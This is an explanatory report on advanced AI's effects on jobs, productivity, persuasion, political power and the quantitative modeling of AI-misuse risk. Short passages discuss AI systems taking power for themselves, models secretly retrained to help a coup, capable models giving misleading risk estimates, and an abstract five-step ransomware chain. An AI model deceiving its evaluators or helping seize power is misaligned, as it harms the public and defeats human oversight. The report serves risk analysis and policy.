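Suppose AI makes 40% of a job instant. The remaining 60% takes as long as before, so the worker can produce at most 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, times as much. Making that 40% ten times faster would already give 1.56 times as much, so speeding up the same tasks further adds little. Larger gains require AI to take over more of the job. The limit is tenfold when AI does 90% of the work instantly and a hundredfold when it does 99%. In a bottleneck model, AI's effects can therefore be small for years and then become very large as it takes over the last few tasks.

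Workers' prospects also depend on which tasks, if any, AI can't do. While production still needs people for some tasks, those who can do them become more valuable, because each hour of their work supports much more output. If AI can do every task for the equivalent of $5 an hour, employers have little reason to pay anyone more than that, except where customers prefer a person.

### When AI automates research and investment

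Growth usually slows when a country adds machines but not workers, because each new machine has fewer people to run it. If AI can do the workers' jobs, owners can add labour by buying more chips. If a $100 AI system produces $50 a year after running costs, and its owner spends $20 of that on more systems, the stock of AI grows by 20% a year. If AI also does the research that improves chips and software, the same $20 buys more each year, and the growth rate rises. Economists often use "explosive growth" to mean growth of 30% a year or more. At 30%, output doubles in 2.6 years, compared with 23 years at 3%.

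Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this loop in detail, and anyone can run the model online with their own assumptions. In the first of its three parts, investment in chips and research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second part converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers". The third calculates total output, some of which goes back into AI. Users can choose between two extreme assumptions about the people AI replaces, either that they all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they all leave the labour force for good.

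Epoch's model has bottlenecks too. Users can set how far AI can substitute for people, how quickly firms can build new capacity, and how much production depends on things in fixed supply, such as land. A run that ends in explosive growth therefore shows what follows from one set of assumptions, but doesn't estimate how likely those assumptions are to be right. The list of tasks is also fixed, so people never move into new kinds of work. Investment is set at the level a benevolent planner would choose for a typical household. Real investors may be more cautious, and because the model has only one typical household, it can't show who gets rich.

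### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect bottlenecks to last much longer. In a presentation to the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". On the future of work, he expects that "everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

They distinguish between inventing a capability and using it. A new model can reach millions of people in a day, but a hospital or factory has to build products around it, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise its work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Productivity rose only after owners redesigned whole buildings around many small motors, which took about 40 years. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their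 reply to critics, explains that they find it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027* because the two sides disagree about what causes social change.

Critics mostly dispute the inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects will be slow. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, adds that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and it is unclear what work they would move to if machines replaced that too. The author asks why Narayanan and Kapoor would call AI normal if they expect it to reach that point within a few decades.

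The critics are right that the speed of change and its eventual size are different questions. Speed still matters a great deal to policy, because a workforce can adjust over 40 years to a change that would be a disaster over four. Electricity may be a poor guide to that speed, because an AI agent can do some of the software work needed to fit AI into a business, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. The agent can't settle liability, though, and Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi complain in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that enthusiasts for advanced AI treat it as something that will dissolve such human institutions.

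### How far has AI spread?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Only 3.7% said they did in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so figures since then aren't comparable with the 2023 figure.

Suppose, for illustration, that the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it kept rising by four points every eight months, it would reach 80% in a little under ten years. If it followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it would take about seven. Either pace would be faster than electricity's adoption but much slower than models of explosive growth require. However, the Census survey counts a firm that tries a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around agents. Use by individuals is much more common,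 and *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys that put it at nearly half of US workers.

Profits are a poor guide to whether AI is making firms more productive. Reorganising a business takes time, so a firm may spend heavily on AI before earning anything from it. Competition may also force firms to pass their savings on to customers, in which case the economy gains without profits rising.

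### More code, few extra releases

Software is the best place to test the bottleneck model, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of each step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work alone, increased their activity by these factors:

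| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The further a stage is from writing code, the smaller the gain. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. An elasticity of 0 would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and a very high one that either could replace the other. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose that both inputs start out equally important and human effort stays the same. If AI multiplies its part by x, output rises by a factor of

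(0.5 × x⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

When x is 2.8, output rises by 24%. If x were infinite, it would rise by only 26%.

Few people are using the extra software, either. More new apps are appearing in three of the four large app marketplaces the economists checked, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch hasn't risen in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves, where better code could save money without being released publicly.

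A company can sometimes get round a bottleneck by automating the slow step as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

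Each reviewer's load doubled, and the company used AI for more of its code review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't increase, which is some evidence that quality held up, although that measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet. The company put no limit on staff use of AI tools, which made it unusually well placed to benefit, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry. Even at this company, developers gained little in the older parts of the code.

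These two studies support the bottleneck model as a description of software today. They also show why forecasters shouldn't assume that today's bottlenecks will last, since human review looked like a firm limit until the company handed much of it to AI.

### Is AI taking young people's jobs?

The strongest evidence of an effect on employment comes from US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work it could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. This shortfall was 15% a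 year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, while the number who left changed little. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace a task, and employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid. The economists don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

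Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise and train a beginner they rarely meet, and the jobs people can do from home are largely the same ones AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI was often indistinguishable from zero.

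Timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, as Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026). But the gap in the payroll data kept widening until June 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end, and it remains after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for remote work. Remote work also doesn't explain why junior workers are hurt most where people use AI to replace tasks. The two causes may be linked. The newsletter Forked Lightning suggests that remote work split junior jobs into digital tasks that AI could later take over.

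Unemployment figures give less support to the idea that AI is to blame. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US graduates. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. But unemployment figures can miss part of the harm, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed.

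AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain and there is no sign of mass job loss. Early figures could make AI's net effect on jobs look worse than it will eventually be. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that new technology destroys jobs before it creates them. It uses US records since 1978 to separate employment at existing firms from the jobs that each new generation of firms adds.

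### Which policy follows from which model?

If the task-based estimates are roughly right, most people will keep their occupations and a minority will have to change. Ordinary labour policies such as retraining, help with finding work, and unemployment insurance suit that situation. The right response to weak junior hiring depends on its cause. Lambert and Schindler think that better management can solve the problems of remote work, but that governments would need more dramatic measures if AI were mainly responsible. A subsidy for firms that hire and train beginners could help in either case.

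Narayanan advises policymakers to improve society's resilience and promote the spread of AI. That is compatible with helping the people who lose out. A review in the legal journal Jotwell observes that his and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms, and the review counts the displacement of workers among those harms.

Retraining works less well if AI takes over most of the tasks in many jobs within a few years, because AI may also take over the work in the new occupation before the worker has earned back the cost of the course. Income support then becomes more important, but the wage taxes that usually fund it raise less relative to national income. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and income from capital makes up the rest. A government that taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15% collects 24% of national income. If the wage share falls to 40%, it collects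 21%, and the economy has to grow by 14% before revenue returns to its old level. A government that expects this outcome should plan to tax capital or consumption more heavily.

Explosive growth would create plenty of wealth to fund income support, but at first most of it would belong to the owners of the chips and models. An investor who earned 30% a year and reinvested everything would have almost 14 times as much after ten years, while people who lived on their wages would have no share in the boom and might lose their jobs to AI. Governments could respond with a public stake in AI companies, a fund that pays dividends to every citizen, or a tax on very large fortunes. They would need to act early, because very rich people can use their money to gain political influence and block such measures later.

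### What would tell the models apart?

Growth figures alone won't settle the matter soon, because the early years of an explosion could look just like a stubborn bottleneck. Some other observations would help earlier:

| What to watch | Task-based | Lasting bottlenecks | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth | up by about a point a year at most | small gains until AI takes over a limiting step | keeps accelerating |
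| Software releases compared with code | both rise modestly | releases stay far behind | releases catch up without more staff |
| Pay for the tasks AI can't do | little change | rises | rises, then falls as AI learns them |
| Return on further investment in AI | falls once firms have automated the easy tasks | falls as other inputs run short | holds up as investment grows |

Comparing firms that have brought staff back to the office with similar firms that haven't would help show whether remote work or AI has reduced hiring of young workers. If junior hiring recovers only at the firms that brought staff back, remote work was probably the main cause. If it stays low at both, AI becomes the more likely explanation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab regularly updates employment figures by age and exposure to AI on its *Canaries dashboard*. An employment gap between experienced workers with more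 and less exposure to AI would be a much more serious sign than a wider gap among the young, because it would mean that AI had begun to replace the judgement and experience that seem to protect older staff.

Tax reform can take years, so a government could use an if-then commitment here too, by passing a law now that takes effect only when a chosen statistic reaches a set level. For example, the law could automatically raise taxes on capital and increase payments to households if the wage share of national income fell by five percentage points. If AI turned out to be a normal technology, the law would cost almost nothing.

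## How would advanced AI affect political power and public debate?

AI could change what voters believe, whose cooperation rulers need, and how much institutions depend on people. Researchers have run large experiments on persuasion, but predictions about political power rest mostly on arguments from incentives and history. The harm from changes in political power would be greater than the harm from persuasion, and harder to reverse.

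### Harm when every system works

People often divide the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend, and misuse, in which somebody uses it unethically. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds structural risk, in which a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives in ways that make harm more likely, even if it works as intended and nobody obviously misuses it. The paper's example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains worked, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one disputed interpretation helped to start the war.

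One sign of a structural risk is that it would stay much the same if one person behaved differently, because everyone else would still face the same pressures. By contrast, a more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and stopping a criminal might prevent misuse.

Tests of single models miss this kind of risk. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants, and so does the average human recruiter. If 20 employers use different recruiters who make independent mistakes, almost no good applicant is rejected everywhere. If all 20 use the model and it makes the same mistakes each time, they all reject the same 5% of good applicants. An evaluation of the model would give an error rate of 5% regardless of how many employers used it.

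### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

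The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically already held about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
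|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours and let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

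The AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters mainly because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making false claims. Limiting the length and speed of political messages might therefore work as a safeguard, although a campaign running an open-weight model could ignore the limit.

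The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

### Would it change an election?

Most of the persuasive effect fades over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

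A point on an agreement scale also does not correspond to a vote. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign persuades 10% of voters to have one such conversation and that 2% of them switch to its candidate from the main rival. That moves 0.2% of all votes and changes the margin by 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close election. If the rival campaign does the same, much of the effect cancels out.

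Even reaching 10% would be difficult. The participants were paid, and their conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. Voters can ignore a message, and they may trust a friend more than any stranger, human or artificial. Cost is a much smaller obstacle. Six replies of 294 words each come to roughly 2,400 tokens, which would cost about 6 cents at $25 per million tokens. A canvasser paid £140 an hour, the rate in the experiment, would cost about £33 for 14 minutes.

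The best reason to doubt that persuasive AI will swing elections is that people's attention is scarce, but AI companies already have it. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that gave its model a political slant could influence its users without buying ads. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power in this way even if every campaign had equal access to it. The danger is greater with one dominant developer than with several whose slants differ. It also depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or fade each time, which the experiments did not test.

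### When rulers need fewer people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could weaken this check by replacing the people whose cooperation a small group needs to seize power. Dafoe gives the example of autonomous weapons, which would let commanders attack without going through officers, who might object to shooting civilians.

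A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If a plot needs n people and each independently has a probability q of refusing or reporting it, the chance that all of them go along with it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each person involved in a plot independently has a 5% chance of stopping it, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of going ahead. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%.

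Copies of an AI model don't make decisions independently as people do, so if one copy obeys or refuses an unlawful order, thousands of others probably will too. It therefore matters a great deal whether the model obeys only its owner or also respects legal limits on the owner's orders. A model that reliably refused to help with a coup could be a stronger safeguard than a divided officer corps, but someone who controls its training could retrain it to help, perhaps secretly.

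A coup of this kind would also require AI that can work unsupervised for long periods. METR's time horizons are weak evidence of whether AI could run a ministry or an army, because they come mostly from software tasks. A ruler also couldn't replace a civil service with AI that cost more than the officials.

A group with exclusive access to a much better model would be harder to resist than one with several rivals that had similar systems. Dafoe explains that information industries tend towards a few large firms because a product is expensive to create and cheap to copy. But secrets leak, and knowing that something is possible can help a competitor to reproduce it.

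To seize power with the help of machines, plotters need to replace only the people who could stop them in the first days. They can then try to coerce or pay the rest, including the workers who repair the drones, run the power stations and supply the chips. Sceptics can reply that machines still depend on these workers, who can go on strike. This dependence makes a complete replacement of human labour unlikely any time soon.

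A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power on their behalf and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but if the plotter went ahead, everyone else would be exposed to it too.

### Losing influence without a coup

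People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function, so they can't neglect people entirely. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.

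Companies that insist on human approval for every decision may lose out to faster rivals. Wages would then shrink as a share of income, and consumers would have less power over what companies produce. Ideologies that destroy their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideologies without human followers. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people.

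People might stay rich throughout this process but lose their say over what the economy is for. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities.

Healthy institutions may correct others, as when governments regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also do harm, and that a remedy in one place may create dependence in another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income to make up for lost wages. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living at a time when it no longer needed their work.

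Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the resistance that a large loss of status and income would provoke. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so major social conflict could begin before the technology can replace them. On this view, a long decline without serious opposition is one of the less likely futures.

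Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to become harder. Companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and states could use AI surveillance to stop protests before they grow. Countries that limited AI might also fall behind those that didn't.

A strike works while employers still need the strikers, so Jedlička's objection is strongest if people organise early. Gradual change gives them more time to organise, but it may never produce an event alarming enough to unite them. Neither paper establishes how likely either outcome is.

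The most important technical question is whether AI mainly complements people or replaces them. Dafoe suggests that technology favoured workers and liberal institutions over the past two centuries partly because the new economies and armies needed them. People will keep much of their bargaining power if they and AI together keep outperforming AI alone, but competition will push them out if their involvement only adds cost and delay. Making AI obedient doesn't solve this problem, because people as a whole could lose influence even if every system followed its instructions.

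### What existing law can reach

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice names harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories must assess. Persuasion suits such assessment fairly well, since a developer can compare a model's persuasiveness with people's before release. Choosing a threshold is harder, because "more persuasive than human experts" would probably cover models that were ordinary products in 2025, and the harm depends on who uses a model, how often and for what.

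Safeguards against AI misuse usually assume that the danger comes from a customer or a thief. They are a poor defence against a seizure of power by the developer's own leaders, or by a government that can give the developer orders. Outside auditors and rules requiring several people to approve changes to a model would be more relevant.

Laws that place duties on a model's developer are least suited to gradual disempowerment, because no developer causes it alone or could prevent it by holding back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met, which such laws can't easily do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that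 risks like this call for coordinated rules, and cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rival countries can agree on them.

Dafoe advises asking whether an existing institution has the authority and competence to handle a problem. Traffic regulators are a reasonable fit for self-driving cars. Competition authorities could deal with a dominant AI company, and election regulators with political chatbots. But few governments, if any, have a body responsible for preserving human influence in general. Setting one up would be especially difficult where people disagree about the goal, as they already do about what social media companies should remove.

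### Measuring reach, concentration and dependence

Regulators could still measure some of the conditions that make these harms possible. For example, they could measure a model's reach to see how many people it could affect if it were slanted. Researchers have proposed reach as a legal criterion for systemic risk.

Competition authorities often measure market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares. Five AI developers with 20% each give a score of 2,000. If one has 60% and the other four have 10% each, the score is 4,000. US authorities consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. But regulators can't tell from market shares whether a company is keeping a far better model for itself, so they would also need to compare developers' best internal systems.

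Dependence is the hardest to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and AI's role in writing and applying laws. They acknowledge that AI that helps people is hard to distinguish from AI that displaces their influence. For example, a benefits office might accept 99% of an AI system's recommendations because the system is excellent or because staff have stopped checking them.

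The office could find out by slipping deliberate errors into the recommendations. If staff caught nine out of ten errors one year and four out of ten two years later, human oversight would have weakened even though the official procedure hadn't changed. The office could also switch the system off for a day and count how many cases staff could still decide. Governments should begin such tests before they rely heavily on AI, while they still have experienced staff whose performance can serve as a baseline.

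## How is a threat model built and turned into a rule?

A threat model traces how someone could cause a specific harm. Developers and regulators use threat models to decide which capabilities to test for and which results should trigger safeguards. The method works better for a cyberattack or the release of a virus than for a gradual loss of political influence, which has no single culprit. Setting a threshold requires several estimates to link the harm to a test score, and an error in any of them can put the threshold in the wrong place.

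### From a harm to the point where AI matters

The analyst starts with a harm specific enough to count. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, but the analyst can count the hospitals that lose access to their computers for a week after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

The modeler next chooses an actor, because the same step can be hard for one attacker and trivial for another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of highly capable institutions. A chatbot that explains basic hacking might greatly improve an amateur's chances but make no difference to an intelligence agency.

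The analyst then lists everything this actor has to do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard methods engineers use to avoid missing a step. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. An event tree starts from the first event and follows its possible consequences.

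Some steps will be bottlenecks, which stop most attempts or use up most of the attacker's time and money. In a 2025 study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources. Where the bottlenecks are depends partly on defences such as spam filters and backup copies. After identifying the bottlenecks, the analyst assesses uplift, which is how AI changes the chance of success at each step compared with the tools the attacker would otherwise use.

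### Why a capability is not yet a risk

A dangerous capability is a source of risk, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) put it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, but the risk also depends on who uses the capability and how well the targets defend themselves. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, express this in a formula:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

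Suppose a model certainly has a capability, there is a 10% chance that someone misuses it in a given year, and there is a 5% chance that such misuse causes serious harm. The annual risk is 0.5%. If the developer restricts access and the chance of misuse falls to 1%, the risk falls to 0.05%, although the model gets the same score in a capability test.

A regulator therefore can't tell from a rule based only on capability how much safety a safeguard adds, or whether it adds enough. Such a rule may also miss dangerous combinations of capabilities. A model that writes malware may be tolerable while attackers still have to find their own victims, but much less tolerable once it can find victims too.

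### An attack in five steps

In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each try once a year to shut down a hospital for ransom. They succeed only if they complete five steps:

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Most that perfect help could multiply total successes by |
|---|---|---|
| Steal an employee's password | 0.5 | 2 |
| Write malware that security software misses | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Spread through the hospital's network | 0.5 | 2 |
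| Destroy the backups before anyone notices | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Keep the hospital offline until it pays | 0.5 | 2 |

If the steps are independent, one attempt succeeds with a probability of

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015

Twenty attempts then give an expected 0.3 successes a year, or about one every three years. If an AI model raises the success rate of the malware step from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected number doubles to 0.6. If it also saves the groups so much time that they attack twice a year, the number doubles again to 1.2. Together, these changes raise the chance of at least one successful attack in a year from 26% to 70%. At $50 million per successful attack, expected damage rises from $15 million a year to $60 million.

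Help with an easy step adds little to the total. Raising a step's success rate from p to 1 multiplies the total by 1/p, so help can add more when the step is harder. If the groups could already steal a password 95% of the time, perfect help with that step would raise the total by only about 5%. This is one reason an alarming demonstration may be weak evidence of risk. For example, criminals who already write convincing scam emails don't gain much from a model that writes them too, unless it lets them send many more.

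Because the estimates are multiplied, defenders can also reduce the total by blocking a step other than the one AI has made easier. Suppose hospitals start keeping copies of their data offline, and the groups' success rate at destroying backups falls from 0.3 to 0.075. The total then falls from 1.2 back to 0.3 successes a year, even though the malware is just as effective.

### When the steps are not independent

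The same groups tend to do well at every step, so a calculation that uses only average success rates can be too low. Suppose that half the groups are skilled and succeed at each step 1.5 times as often as the average, while the other half succeed half as often as the average. The average for every step is unchanged, but a skilled group now completes all five steps 11.4% of the time. The 20 groups together succeed 1.14 times a year without any help from AI, almost four times the 0.3 given by the simple calculation.

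AI's contributions to different steps are also correlated. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it from security software. If a model raises the success rate of each of the five steps by a fifth, the overall success rate rises about 2.5-fold (1.2⁵). An evaluator who tested one step at a time could dismiss each gain as minor.

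Most current risk models still assume that their quantities are independent, partly because estimating how they depend on each other is laborious. An analyst would need to estimate the relationship between each of ten pairs for a model with five quantities, and 45 pairs for a model with ten. Analysts who lack the data for this may do better with a shorter chain.

### Two ways to estimate the numbers

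Two research groups have proposed methods for turning threat models into numerical estimates. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, builds a separate model for each scenario. Murray and colleagues first estimate the damage attackers would do without AI. Experts then estimate, as ranges, how the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the success rates and the damage per attack would change if an AI model reached a given score on a benchmark. A computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times and calculates the damage each time, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The resulting spread of outcomes supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

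SaferAI applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using scores from two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. 2025 AI systems increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine. All four quantities contributed to the increase. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

The evidence behind those results is thin. Nine human experts estimated the uplift for one of the nine scenarios, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Language models stood in for the experts on the other eight, and one person checked the models' answers for implausible values. The models' estimates of probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of uplift in quantities such as the number of attackers were much lower. The human experts also disagreed most about those quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers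 for decisions at this stage.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose scammers use AI in 60% of their attempts, and that an attempt succeeds 30% of the time with AI and 10% without it. The overall success rate is

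0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22

An analyst can also use the same network to reason from outcomes to causes. If an attempt has succeeded, the probability that the scammer used AI is 0.18 / 0.22, or 82%. The analyst can therefore use an incident, a benchmark score or a new spam filter to update the estimates throughout the network. The paper illustrates the approach with phishing, in which scammers trick people into handing over passwords or money.

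Bayesian networks quickly become unwieldy because a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks to calculate its scenarios, so the two methods differ mainly in what they represent. SaferAI follows particular attacks in detail, which helps to show where a defence would do most good and what the damage might cost. The January 2026 paper models the wider system of attackers and defenders to judge whether the combined evidence puts an AI model over a threshold. A regulator could reasonably use both, and a large difference between their results would show which assumptions need more work.

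### Why AI is harder to model than a reactor

These methods come largely from nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident. Because a reactor has a fixed design, engineers can list its pumps, valves and power supplies, work out how each might fail, and look up how often similar parts have failed.

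Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose AI system, because people use it for purposes its developer never considered. Unlike a valve, an attacker also looks for ways round the safety system. Attackers adapt to defences, so threat models built on past attacks soon go out of date, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

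In 2026, 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance met to discuss the obstacles to better estimates. Jackson and colleagues report from the workshop that data are scarce even for cyberattacks. Incident reports seldom record whether the attacker used AI, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. Researchers are also losing their baseline, because once most attackers routinely use AI, there will be no ordinary attacks without it for comparison. They may then have to recruit volunteers and give only some of them access to a model.

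Expert judgement has to fill the gaps, but few people understand both AI and, say, the production of pathogens. Good general forecasters may help, though it is unclear how well they can judge a technical step they know little about. Language models are cheap and always available, but using them to estimate the danger of language models is circular, and a sufficiently capable one might have reasons to give a misleading answer.

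It is also hard to check whether an estimate was accurate. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes at issue haven't happened, and the purpose of threat modeling is to prevent them. Researchers can at least check parts of a model. For example, a controlled trial could test whether novices with AI complete one step of the chain as often as the experts predicted. They can also vary an uncertain input to see whether the estimate changes much. If it doesn't, an error in that input matters less.

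Finally, an analyst can only add up the scenarios somebody has thought of, so many current estimates are best read as lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound is enough to show that a danger deserves attention, and often to compare two defences, but a low total doesn't prove that a model is safe. The problem is worse for loss of control, where the AI system itself is the actor and there are few past cases to suggest which scenarios to include.

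### From acceptable risk to a test score

A risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable and how often. Under US aviation rules, for instance, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Nobody can measure such a figure directly for a new AI model, so developers use capability thresholds, which specify what a model must not be able to do unless extra safeguards are in place.

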